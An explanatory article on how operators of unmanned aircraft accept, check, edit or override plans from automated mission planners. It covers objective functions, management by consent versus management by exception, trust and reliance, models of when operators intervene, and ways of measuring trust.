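# How operators of unmanned aircraft accept, edit and override automated mission plans

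## What the planner proposes and what the operator decides

An automated mission planner is software that assigns tasks, routes and times to one or more unmanned aircraft. Its plan goes to a human operator at a ground control station (the desk, screens and radio links used to control the aircraft), who can let the plan run, change part of it, reject it, or steer an aircraft manually. Human-factors researchers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automation, watches it, and steps in when needed.

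Automated planners are a response to a staffing problem. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) noted that unmanned vehicles typically needed several operators, often many more than a comparable crewed vehicle, while the US Department of Defense already foresaw one person controlling several aircraft. Software makes this conceivable because, under time pressure, it can plan routes and assign tasks faster and more accurately than people. But it can also produce a plan that anyone with a map and a radio would recognize as wrong, so the operator keeps a say in it.

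### From tasks to a plan

The forms an operator fills in show what information a planner uses. Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho (2024), in *Extending QGroundControl for automated mission planning of UAVs*, added automated planning to QGroundControl, an open-source ground-station program. For each aircraft, the operator enters its position, fuel, sensors and vehicle type, which determines its range, ceiling, top speed and cost per hour. The operator then places tasks on the map as points, paths or areas, marks whether each is mandatory, and adds start and end times if they matter. Two tasks can also be linked so that one must end before the other begins, or so that the same aircraft must do both. The operator draws no-fly zones on the map as polygons.

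The planner must then choose which aircraft does each task, in what order, with which sensor, in what flight profile (fast or economical, for instance) and under which ground station. Constraints are conditions that a plan either meets or fails. For example, no route may cross a no-fly zone, no aircraft may leave the radio range of its station or run out of fuel, and every task must fall inside its time window. A plan that meets every constraint is a candidate plan. Before any constraint applies, the number of ways to divide and order the tasks grows from 24 for two aircraft and three tasks to more than a billion for four aircraft and ten tasks.

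To choose among them the planner needs an objective function, a formula that turns each plan into a number. A simple one reads:

score = (w₁ × value of tasks done) − (w₂ × finishing time) − (w₃ × fuel burned)

The weights determine how much of one goal the planner will give up for another. If each minute adds one penalty point and each kilogram of fuel adds two, the planner will accept up to two extra minutes to save a kilogram. Clare pointed out that programmers usually fix both the variables and the weights before the mission, though operators could change the weights in his simulator while the vehicles were moving.

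Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho wait longer before weighting the goals against one another. They optimise quantities including finishing time, cost, risk, fuel, distance and the number of aircraft used. These conflict, so the search returns a set of plans, the Pareto frontier, in which no plan can improve on one quantity without getting worse on another. A decision aid then ranks the plans using weights set by the operator, who rates the importance of each quantity from very low to very high. The aid also drops near-duplicates.

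When a vehicle or sensor fails, or a new task arrives, the planner either repairs the old plan or computes a new one within a limited time. Clare's simulator also proposed a new plan whenever the software found one at least five per cent better than the current plan by the planner's own measure. A button then turned green and flashed, and a sound played.

### When the best score belongs to the wrong plan

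Take an invented mission with two aircraft, A and B, and three tasks: photograph a bridge, search a field, inspect a road. Doing all three earns 90 points. Each minute until the last task ends costs one point, and each kilogram of fuel costs two. If A did everything alone it would run out of fuel, so that plan fails a constraint. Two of the remaining candidates look like this:

| Plan | Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Finish | Fuel | Score |
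| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | bridge, then road | field | 30 min | 10 kg | 90 − 30 − 20 = 40 |
| 2 | bridge | field, then road | 36 min | 11 kg | 90 − 36 − 22 = 32 |

The planner proposes plan 1. But the operator has just heard over the radio that a crowd has gathered in a village between the bridge and the road, and plan 1 would send A low over that village. Plan 2 brings B to the road from the other side. Nobody has drawn a no-fly zone round the village, and the formula has no term for people on the ground, so the worse plan scores higher even though the calculation is correct. A penalty of more than eight points for flying over the crowd would put plan 2 first.

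Adjusting the existing weights would not put plan 2 ahead, because plan 1 is quicker and uses less fuel. A Pareto planner that compared plans on the same quantities would discard plan 2 before the operator saw a list. If she did get plan 2 flying, Clare's five-per-cent rule would make the button flash for plan 1, which scores 25 per cent higher.

Engineers call such planners brittle, which Clare uses to mean that an algorithm can consider only the measurable quantities its designers judged critical in advance and cannot respond to events they did not foresee. Adding terms to the formula helps up to a point. Howe and colleagues, whose work Clare reviews, built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network. They argued that a person's full objective is hard to code because people probably weigh things in non-linear ways and some of the information never reaches the algorithm.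 A planner with a billion candidate plans may also have to take shortcuts in its search, which can lead it to choose a plan that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

These faults look much alike to the operator. In an experiment before Clare's, the planner's objective function was fixed, and about 35 per cent of participants said in surveys after the trials that the planner frustrated them. Some wrote that they did not always understand what it was doing, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

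### The operator's choices

She can accept plan 1 unread, which takes the least effort. Verification, which means inspecting the plan before deciding, takes some time and helps only if the display shows the relevant information. A timeline of tasks would not show her the village, but a map with routes on it might. If she spots the problem, she can edit the plan by moving the road task to B, or by drawing a no-fly zone and letting the planner try again. She can also reject the plan outright, or take manual control and either steer A directly or place its waypoints, the map positions an aircraft flies to in turn. Rejection and manual control are both overrides, since her decision replaces the automation's.

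Clare's simulator implemented the middle options. The replan button opened a screen with three coloured shapes, one for the current schedule, one for the planner's proposal and one for a working copy. Operators could ask "what if?" by dragging an unassigned task into the working copy, and the planner would try to fit it in and redraw the shape. Sometimes the vehicles could not cover everything, and a task stayed unassigned. The operator then either accepted the working schedule or cancelled, which kept the current one.

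Cancelling took less work than editing, so the ranking by effort is only rough. The difficulties of rejecting a plan tend to come later, because whatever prompted the new plan is still there and the aircraft are still flying the old one. Accepting a plan may also commit the operator to less than she thinks. In Clare's system, the planner sent the vehicles a list of tasks in order of priority and the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, so the operator approved something closer to a set of priorities than a set of routes.

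Manual control takes the most work. The operator has to manage fuel, timing, no-fly zones and the distance from B herself, which leaves her less attention for B. Before QGroundControl was extended, for example, operators had to enter waypoints for every aircraft and could see the waypoint plan of only one aircraft at a time.

### Consent, exception and doing nothing

The operator may also do nothing, in which case the system's design determines what happens. Under management by consent, the system carries out a proposal only if the operator approves it. Under management by exception, it carries out the proposal unless she vetoes it within a set time. These are levels five and six on the ten-level scale of automation developed by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human.

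The two rules differ much more when the operator is busy on the radio as plan 1 arrives. Under consent, the aircraft carry on as before, but under exception, A crosses the village. Now suppose that B's camera fails and the planner hands the field to A. If the operator doesn't respond, the field is searched under exception but not under consent. Which rule is safer depends on whether the old plan or the new one is worse. The rules also differ in what someone can learn from the log afterwards. Under exception, a plan that ran may be one the operator checked and liked, one she never opened, or one she disliked but had no time to stop.

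Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the idea to writers on industrial management such as Frederick Taylor, who advised managers in 1911 to read only condensed reports in which an assistant had pointed out the unusually good and bad results. Engineers applied it to human-machine systems in the mid-1970s, with computers in the assistant's place.

Dekker and Woods gave practising controllers, pilots and dispatchers simulated incidents to resolve under proposed future rules for air traffic control. The controllers had trouble deciding when to intervene. Intervening early was hard to justify because it held up traffic, and hard to carry out because of the workload. Intervening late meant taking over a situation that might already be deteriorating. Having a computer flag the exceptions shifted the difficulty to setting the threshold, which typically triggered too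 early or too late. Drones have no pilots aboard to share the problem, as those aircraft did, and a timed veto adds a deadline to the decision about when to intervene.

*Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent in general and most often cited control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Pilots are least able to use a veto when time is short and workload is high, so those who chose exception for these conditions were in effect choosing to let the automation act.

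### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Whether the operator accepts plan 1 depends partly on whether she trusts the planner. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the usual source for the definitions, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. Reliance is a behaviour, leaving a task to the automation. Lee and See took this distinction from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances permit.

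In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, an interview study with six drone operators, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues follow Sheridan in treating trustworthiness as an objective measure of the automation and trust as a person's subjective judgement. Calibration is the match between the two. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely an operator's trust varies with differences in capability; an operator who trusts a good planner and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function at a particular moment. The operator in the example should trust the planner a great deal on fuel and hardly at all on crowds, a difference that a single rating of "trust in the system" would hide.

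The standard terms for relying too much or too little on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they found false alarms to be a common cause. For mission plans, misuse means accepting a wrong plan and disuse means rejecting a right one.

It is hard to decide which plans are wrong. An experimenter who marked plans by the planner's own formula would record our operator's rejection of plan 1 as disuse, and a colleague's unread acceptance of it as appropriate reliance. An experimenter who counted the people in the village would record the rejection as appropriate and the acceptance as misuse. One bad outcome doesn't prove misuse, either. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be incorrect, since monitoring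 also takes effort. They also concede that reliance comes in degrees. In an edited plan, for example, the operator has kept the planner's choices for the bridge and the field but replaced its choice for the road.

Trust influences whether people rely on automation, but does not determine it. In Lee and See's model, workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation also shape what a person intends to do, and a shortage of time or a mistake in setting up the system can still prevent the person from acting on that intention. A busy operator may therefore accept a plan she distrusts. For example, she may think the planner is poor at this kind of job, but an alternative to plan 1 would take her four minutes to work out and B has just reported a fault, so she presses accept. Under management by exception, the plan would go ahead without her pressing anything. In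 both cases, a researcher who inferred trust from the log would wrongly conclude that she trusted the planner.

An operator may also think highly of the planner and still place the waypoints herself, because describing the task to the software would take longer than flying there. Self-confidence also affects the choice. In Lee and Moray's 1994 work on process control, operators tended to choose manual control when they were sure of themselves and doubted the automation, and automatic control when they were unsure of themselves. An operator may even override a plan occasionally without thinking it is bad. Lee and See describe people who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the system behaves.

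## Theories of when an operator will step in

The earliest theories of when an operator will step in come from experiments with simulated factories, where people could switch a process between automatic and manual control. Researchers treated trust as a number that rises and falls with what the operator sees, then added a rule that predicts the operator's action from that number. Later models extended the idea to people working with a scheduler for several vehicles. A separate approach, borrowed from economics, leaves trust out and compares the average loss from each choice.

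### Trust against self-confidence

In the late 1980s Bonnie Muir began applying theories of trust between people to machines, and her central idea was that operators intervene more as they lose trust. Accounts differ on what that trust rests on at first. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit Muir with the view that the operator first forms an accurate mental model of the system and can predict what it will do. But a 1996 experiment by Muir and Neville Moray suggested that trust grows first out of faith, then dependability, and then predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates running a simulated pasteuriser plant and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. If trust does begin as faith, a new drone operator will accept her first plans before she has any evidence about the planner.

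Trust is only half of the comparison that Lee and Moray proposed in 1992, after studying how operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant responded to faults. The other half is the operator's confidence in his or her own manual control. In symbols, with trust T and self-confidence S on the same scale:

use the automation if T > S

take manual control if T < S

Suppose two operators rate their trust in the mission planner at 60 out of 100. One rates her confidence in her own route planning at 40 and leaves the planner on, while the other rates hers at 80 and takes over. A researcher who asked them only about trust in the planner could not predict this difference.

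Operators don't switch as soon as their trust and self-confidence cross, although the rule implies that they would. Lee and Moray's time-series analysis showed that trust depended on current and recent faults and performance, and on its own earlier level. Researchers call this inertia, and it means that trust takes time to fall after a fault and to recover after a repair. Lee and Moray's 1994 analysis found a similar pattern in behaviour. Use of the automatic controller depended on the difference between trust and self-confidence, on whether the operator was already using it, and on the operator's personal bias towards manual or automatic control.

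Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, a simulation study from 2015, give a compact equation of this type for one person working with several machines:

T(k) = A₁T(k−1) + B₁P(k) − B₂P(k−1) + D₁F(k) − D₂F(k−1)

Here k counts time steps, P is a machine's performance, F is its fault rate, and the other letters are constants that depend on the person, the machine and the task. The first term represents the inertia. Wang and colleagues then reverse Lee and Moray's rule. To prevent overtrust, they have the operator take manual control when trust rises above an upper limit and hand it back when trust falls below a lower one. This rule would be a poor prediction of what people do unprompted, since an operator who trusts a machine too much has no reason of her own to take over.

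### A threshold for switching

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, gave the rule a psychological mechanism. They extended decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 as an account of single choices. In this theory, a person's attention moves between possible outcomes during deliberation, and each moment of attention shifts their preference towards one option. The person decides when the preference crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee modelled a sequence of these choices, in which each decision affects what the operator sees next.

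Their model has three steps. First, the operator forms a belief B about how capable the automation is, and another about her own manual control. When she can see the true capability C, the belief moves towards it:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

The constant b₁ represents display quality. At b₁ = 1 the operator sees the capability perfectly but one step late, and at b₁ = 100 she can barely sense a gradual change. When she cannot see the capability at all, her belief drifts back towards its initial value at a rate of 1/b₀.

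Second, trust and self-confidence follow the beliefs with a lag:

T(n) = (1−s) × T(n−1) + s × B_auto(n) + noise

S(n) = (1−s) × S(n−1) + s × B_manual(n) + noise

A small s means strong inertia. Third, the operator's preference is the difference between the two, P(n) = T(n) − S(n). An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and one in manual control switches back when P rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

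An invented example shows how this delays her. It uses s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, values that Gao and Lee used, and leaves out the noise. The operator's trust in the planner starts at 0.9, and her self-confidence stays at 0.6. When the planner deteriorates and her belief about it drops to 0.2, her trust falls to 0.55, 0.38 and 0.29 over the next three steps. Trust is below self-confidence from the first step, but she takes over only at the third, when the difference reaches −0.31. When the planner recovers and her belief returns to 0.9, trust passes self-confidence at the second step, but she hands control back only at the fifth.

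An operator who has taken manual control takes even longer to return to the automation if she can't see how well it is working. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose capability is always visible, such as a radar display that a controller can watch without acting on it, from automation that people can judge only by using it, such as the sorting tray of a photocopier. In their simulations, people noticed sooner that the automation had recovered, and returned to it more readily, when its capability stayed visible. They suggest this partly explains why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's pump experiment, while participants in other studies resumed using repaired automation immediately. An automated mission planner probably falls between the two types. It can keep proposing plans while the operator flies manually, but she can't see how the plans she ignored would have turned out.

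Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser in four-minute trials. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual control and grew larger from trial to trial. Some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and others unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how much people used the automatic control, depending on the condition.

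Changing individual parts of the model was more informative. In the condition with the best fit, removing the threshold cut the fit from 79 to 6 per cent, because simulated operators then switched back and forth between modes within a trial, whereas real participants nearly always stayed in one mode. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cut the fit to 4 per cent because the first decision became permanent. Removing the lag in trust, by setting s to 1, only reduced the fit to 77 per cent. Giving the simulated operators a perfect display raised it to 80 per cent, but Gao and Lee rejected this change because the plant did not have such a display.

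These figures are much stronger evidence for the threshold than for slow-moving trust as the cause of late switching. Trust may well have inertia, as participants' own ratings suggested, but that inertia may have had little effect on when they switched. The test was also lenient, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit is weak evidence that a theory is right.

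The choice between modes is steep as well as delayed. Gao and Lee summarised their simulated operators with an S-shaped curve, similar in form to the one Lee and Moray had found for real ones:

chance of automatic control = 100 / (1 + exp(−5.13 × (T − S + 0.09)))

When trust and self-confidence are equal, the curve gives a 61 per cent chance of automatic control, which reflects a bias towards automation. The chance rises to 95 per cent when trust is 0.5 higher than self-confidence, and falls to 11 per cent when it is 0.5 lower.

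### How trust changes the work with a scheduler

A pasteuriser operator chooses between two modes, but most of what a drone operator does with a planner falls between them. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) models these intermediate actions using system dynamics, which represents a process as quantities that accumulate and the rates that increase or decrease them. The simulated operator supervises vehicles searching an area of 4,150 map cells for 20 minutes. She intervenes by asking for a new schedule and by creating search tasks, which tell the planner to send a vehicle to a place she thinks is worth searching. Creating a search task is an edit because the planner still assigns the vehicles.

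The loop begins with how fast the vehicles cover new ground. The operator perceives this rate late and smoothed, with a delay of 150 seconds. She compares the perceived rate V with the rate she expects, E:

G = (E − V) / E

A positive gap G means the operator is disappointed. Her expectation moves towards what she perceives, with a time constant of 190 seconds, so she gradually gets used to whatever the system delivers.

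In the trust module, the gap determines how capable she thinks the planner is, and trust T moves towards that judgement. Written slightly more simply than in the thesis, the equations are:

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(4m × (G − G₀)))

dT/dt = (Q − T) / τ

Q is the perceived capability of the planner, from 0 to 1. Clare set the steepness m to 3 and the midpoint G₀ to 13 per cent. Q is 0.83 with no gap, 0.50 at a gap of 13 per cent and about 0.12 at 30 per cent. Trust starts at 88 per cent and has a time constant τ of 410 seconds. If the planner suddenly looked useless, trust would take nearly seven minutes of a 20-minute mission to move 63 per cent of the way to its new level.

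The interventions module turns trust into a number of search tasks, R, per two minutes:

R = R_min + (R_max − R_min) / (1 + exp(4k × (T − T₀)))

R_min is 1.9, R_max is 8, k is 2 and T₀ is 25 per cent. Lower trust therefore means more search tasks, with a steep rise once trust drops below about half. Requests for a new schedule follow at 1.1 per search task. A further curve gives the effect of the search tasks on the search, in cells per second:

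H = H_min + (H_max − H_min) / (1 + exp(−4q × (R − R₀)))

Here H_min is −1, H_max is 2, q is 0.6 and R₀ is 2.85. The planner alone contributes 2.9 cells per second, and an operator who steers it well can increase that by more than two-thirds. Together they cover less new ground as the number of unsearched cells falls.

Interventions also take time. Clare allows 2.8 seconds for each search task and 6.5 seconds for each new schedule. Other duties, such as identifying targets and answering messages, fill 30 per cent of the operator's time at the start of the mission and about 6 per cent at the end. Once she is busy more than 70 per cent of the time, a multiplier reduces H. It falls to 70 per cent of its original value when she is busy 80 per cent of the time, and to 10 per cent when she is busy 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the results of these equations for the start of a mission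 at different initial levels of trust.

| Trust | Search tasks per two minutes | Time busy | Operator's contribution (cells per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.0 | 46% | −0.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 52% | +0.1 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 71% | +1.9 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 85% | +0.8 |

The best operator in this model is fairly distrustful, because the planner searches short-sightedly and benefits from being steered, but she does not steer so much that the work overloads her. The best level of trust would be higher for a better planner, or for one that needs time to settle after each change. Clare's results therefore show how much trust suits one particular planner, which is a reason not to treat 25 per cent as a target.

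The curve for H gives an operator who never intervenes a contribution of almost −1. This is hard to believe, because she should leave the search exactly as good as the planner makes it, a contribution of zero. Clare avoids this problem by keeping R at 1.9 or above, but he drew the curve through only three points: the averages of his low performers, his high performers and all missions together. The low performers created few search tasks and covered less ground than the planner did with an operator who always agreed, but something else they did may have caused the shortfall.

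In the model, trust can also fall when nothing is wrong with the planner. As the vehicles run out of unsearched cells, they cover new ground more slowly, and the operator's expectation lags behind the decline. With the planner working at a constant 2.9 cells per second, Clare's values produce a lasting gap of about 13 per cent, enough to reduce perceived capability to half. A real operator who can see the map filling up would presumably allow for this.

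Some data support the link from trust to search tasks. Clare used operators' satisfaction with the planner's schedules as a proxy for trust, and found a correlation of −0.39 with the number of search tasks. The model reproduced the missions he fitted it to. In a later experiment, it also predicted the benefit of lowering initial trust among frequent video-game players, but its predictions for participants as a whole were accurate only when their measured responses were used as inputs.

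An early version of the model resembled Gao and Lee's more closely. It contained a "desire" to change the schedule that built up as performance disappointed the operator, triggered an intervention at a threshold, and then reset to zero. When Clare removed this mechanism, the model fit the rates of search tasks and new schedules better, and it fit performance and workload as well as before. The pasteuriser model, however, had needed the threshold. The most likely reason for the difference is that the decisions are of different kinds. Taking over a whole plant is a rare and demanding switch, and people put it off. Adding a search task takes a few seconds, so an operator can do it a little more often as her trust declines. A theory of when operators step in may need a threshold for manual control and, for edits, a rate that changes gradually with trust.

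### When checking is worth the trouble

Neither trust model includes verification, and whether an operator should verify depends on how much effort it takes. The following example is invented and scored in arbitrary points.

A bad plan that goes ahead costs 100. Manual control costs 20 in effort and lost time, and never fails. Checking a plan costs 5 and catches 80 per cent of bad plans, and the operator then flies those missions by hand. If b is the share of plans that are bad, the average costs are:

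accept unread: 100b

check first: 5 + b × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100) = 5 + 36b

manual control: 20

When 90 per cent of plans are good, b is 0.1. The expected loss is 10 for accepting the plan unread, 8.6 for checking it and 20 for manual control, so the operator should check. The next table varies the planner's quality and adds a busy operator, for whom the check itself adds a loss of 8 because other work has to wait.

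| Good plans | Accept unread | Check (costs 5) | Check (costs 8) | Manual control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 20 |
| 85% | 15 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 23 | 26 | 20 |

Checking a plan is worthwhile only when the expected gain exceeds the points lost by checking. Catching a bad plan raises the score from 20 to 100, and the operator catches 80 per cent of bad plans, so checking gains an average of 64 points per bad plan. Each check deducts 5 points, so the break-even share of bad plans is b = 5/64, which means about 92 per cent of plans are good. If workload raises the deduction to 8 points, the break-even point moves to 8/64, or 87.5 per cent good plans. When 90 per cent of plans are good, an operator whose opinion of the planner hasn't changed should therefore read the plan on a quiet day but accept it unread on a busy one.

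The calculation favours checking by assuming that she never rejects a good plan by mistake. If 90 per cent of plans are good, and she wrongly rejects one good plan in ten and flies those by hand too, the average loss from checking rises from 8.6 to 10.4 points, which is more than she loses by accepting plans unread. A display that makes good plans look suspicious could therefore do as much damage as one that hides bad plans.

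Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, asked people to search simulated buildings with advice from a robot that had surveyed each one first. A search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but light armour carried a 20-second penalty if the building contained gunmen. Light armour is therefore faster on average if the chance of gunmen is below 20 per cent. If only time matters, a participant who puts that chance at 25 per cent after the robot has reported an empty building should disregard its advice, even though she thinks it is probably right.

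Akash and colleagues nevertheless used agreement with the robot as evidence of trust. In their model, trust and workload are hidden, and each is either high or low. The probability of moving between levels depends on the latest recommendation, whether the previous one proved reliable, and how much the robot explains. They assumed that trust affects only whether people agree, and that workload affects only how long they take. These assumptions reduced the data they needed, but they also mean the model can't represent the busy operator in the table above, who agrees because she has no time to check.

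### Do people weigh costs like this?

Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman published an expected-value analysis in 2000 to help decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task. Gao and Lee consider it useful guidance for designers but deny that it describes how people choose. In their account, people deliberately weigh the probability and severity of an outcome while also reacting emotionally to how vividly they can picture it. They consider trust largely emotional. On this view, an operator who watched a vehicle crash last week will read every plan for a while, even if the crash barely changes her estimate of how often plans are bad.

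The behaviour in the pasteuriser experiments provides less evidence than it might seem to against the theory that operators weigh the disadvantages of each mode. An operator who did this would also spend whole trials in one mode, because one is usually better than the other. She would also hesitate to switch if switching took effort or if she could infer little about the next hour from a single fault. Delay is evidence against the theory only when she keeps using the worse mode after she has good reason to know that it is worse. Experimenters can create that situation by deducting points for taking over, but nobody tells an operator on a real mission the penalty for each choice.

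Responsibility also changes how heavily an operator weighs each outcome. Suppose the operator in the invented example expects to be blamed for a bad plan she never opened, and so counts it as a loss of 150 points, while a bad plan that she checked honestly but missed still counts as 100. Checking is then worthwhile until about 96 per cent of plans are good. An analyst can explain almost any behaviour by adding losses of this kind afterwards, so the theory is testable only if someone fixes them before observing what people do. The trust models can't be adjusted in this way, but they have no variable for blame.

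Clare left safety policies out of his model, along with vehicle failures and communication delays, to keep it manageable. But a standing order to inspect every route near a town would make operators check plans whatever they thought of the planner. An order never to fly by hand beyond a certain range would keep them from overriding a planner they had stopped trusting. In both cases, the operator's behaviour would reflect the order rather than their trust in the planner.

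The models partly account for habit, though not by that name. Lee and Moray found that past use of the automatic controller helped to predict present use, and the thresholds in Gao and Lee's model keep an operator in her current mode. But an operator who has pressed accept two hundred times may press it again without comparing her trust in the automation with her self-confidence.

Changes in workload can help distinguish some of these accounts. Suppose radio traffic doubles while the planner performs as well as before. Under Lee and Moray's rule, the operator's behavior should not change unless the traffic also lowers her self-confidence. In Clare's model, she creates as many search tasks as before, but they are less useful. Clare notes that his participants reported relying on the automation when they were busy, an effect his model does not include. Under the cost calculation, she reads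 fewer plans and accepts more of them. To find out which account is right, an experimenter needs to measure her trust separately from her acceptance of plans.

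## How trust and its calibration are measured

Researchers can ask operators how much they trust a planner, or they can watch what operators do with its plans. The two methods often give different results. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed thirty measures and sorted them into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. To identify what each measure captures, they used a model of trust between people in organisations that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995. In that model, a person judges how trustworthy the other party is, and this judgement, influenced by a general readiness to trust, produces an attitude. The person then weighs the attitude against the perceived risk and acts, and the outcome shapes the next judgement. Questionnaires capture the judgement and the attitude, whereas behaviour also reflects the perceived risk.

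### Questionnaires after the mission

The most cited questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements, some about trust (such as that the system is reliable) and others about distrust (such as that it is deceptive or that using it will end in harm). Researchers either report trust and distrust separately or reverse the distrust answers and combine all twelve into one score. Because the checklist is long, they usually hand it out after a block of trials or at the end of the study, so an operator who has dealt with forty plans has to rate them all together from memory.

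In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) name the checklist as one of only three measures of trust in automation that were systematically developed and validated. Researchers wrote most of the others for a single study, using questions that appeared to measure trust. However, Kohn and colleagues later reported that the checklist is less sensitive than other measures and that its scores lean positive. Some studies also found that trust and distrust vary separately. If so, an operator who trusts the planner on fuel but is wary of its routes near towns could get the same middling score as one with no strong opinion.

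In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure only trust in competence. They decided against the checklist by Jian and colleagues, who had never grouped its items into labelled dimensions, and instead took eight items from a scale by Wildman and colleagues.

Successors to the checklist divide trust into parts. The Trust in Automated Systems Test, which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has nine items on how well respondents understand the system and how well they think it performs. An operator who knows that her planner ignores crowds could score high on understanding and low on performance. Körber's scale has 19 items in five groups, one of them about the developers' intentions. Ullman and Malle let respondents skip any of their 16 questions that don't make sense for the system, such as questions about moral character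 when the system is a scheduler. Schaefer asks for percentages, such as how often a robot will do a certain thing. An experimenter can check these answers against the robot's record, which isn't possible with an answer like "somewhat agree".

Researchers use their own questions more often than any of these. An earlier review that Kohn and colleagues cite found that 31 per cent of the measures it covered were custom scales, most with a single item. This makes results hard to compare between studies.

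Trust ratings can also rise when the machine has not improved. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007), twelve young adults supervised a simulated armed ground vehicle that selected targets and fired automatically. They completed five trials at each of three levels of vehicle competence and rated their trust after every trial. Average trust rose from 58 to 78 at the lowest level and stayed at about 85 and 90 at the other two. Freedy and colleagues suggest that once operators know a vehicle will make mistakes, they trust it to make those mistakes. But participants also learned to drive the least competent vehicle closer to its targets, where it shot more accurately. Their missions became shorter, and they may have been rating the results of their own help.

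### Ratings during the task

Researchers can ask short questions more often. In their pasteuriser experiments, Lee and Moray asked participants "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" and also asked about their confidence in manual control. Asking both is useful because the theory concerns the difference between trust and that confidence.

Ficke and colleagues designed an hour-long simulated rescue mission for one participant working with two drones and two ground vehicles. Every ten minutes, participants rate in a pop-up how much they trust each vehicle, and the whole team, to do what is expected from then on. They complete an eight-item scale only before the mission, halfway through and afterwards. Vehicles fail after about 10, 30 or 50 minutes, for example by missing a bomb, so the ratings should show how trust falls and recovers. Ficke and colleagues published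 the design while they were still collecting data, so their paper does not show how well the ratings work.

Ten minutes may be too long an interval to see the fall itself, because with the time constant in Clare's model, trust moves about three-quarters of the way to its new level in that time. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes an experiment by Kaniarasu and colleagues in which people gave trust feedback every twenty seconds while driving a robot round obstacles and responding to secondary tasks. Desai found an even quicker method, in which participants indicate only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last report. This hardly interrupts the task, but it doesn't distinguish a large drop in trust after a crash from a small one after a slightly awkward turn.

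Frequent ratings let researchers plot trust as a curve and compare it with the automation's reliability over time. Kohn and colleagues prefer the area under this curve to a single score at the end. However, the area alone doesn't show when trust was high or low. Trust of 80 in the first half of a mission and 40 in the second produces the same area as the reverse, but if the planner failed only in the second half, only the first pattern matches its reliability.

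Asking operators to rate their trust also changes the task. One study of workload found that repeatedly giving people a six-item scale raised their workload by 18 per cent, and that a single item measured workload just as well. No one had thoroughly compared trust measures in this way when Kohn and colleagues wrote their review. A question about trust might also prompt an operator to check the next plan more carefully, which would change the behaviour the experimenter wanted to explain.

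### What operators do with the plans

A mission log records every decision without interrupting the operator. It is hard to interpret, however, because each behaviour that researchers use as a sign of trust or distrust could have other causes.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting a plan unread | High trust | No time to read it; little at stake |
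| Verifying a plan | Low trust | A standing order; a quiet shift |
| Rejecting a plan | Low trust | News that the planner lacks |
| Many overrides | Low trust | Many bad plans; an override that takes one click |
| Much time in manual mode | Low trust | Difficulty in handing control back; high self-confidence |

Kohn and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is following a recommendation or an alarm, from reliance, which is not intervening in what the automation does. Accepting a plan under management by consent is compliance, while letting one run under management by exception is closer to reliance.

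Operators may accept most automated plans because they would have made the same choices themselves, not because they trust the planner. Some experimenters therefore have people decide first, then show them the recommendation, and count only the cases where the two differ. Suppose an operator accepts nine of ten plans, including all eight that match her own. She followed the planner in one of the two cases where they differed, so her compliance rate is 50 per cent instead of 90.

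Verification can indicate doubt, but Kohn and colleagues mention evidence that it can also become routine when operators have too little to do. Experimenters sometimes add a penalty, such as 30 seconds per check, so that people check only when they see a reason to.

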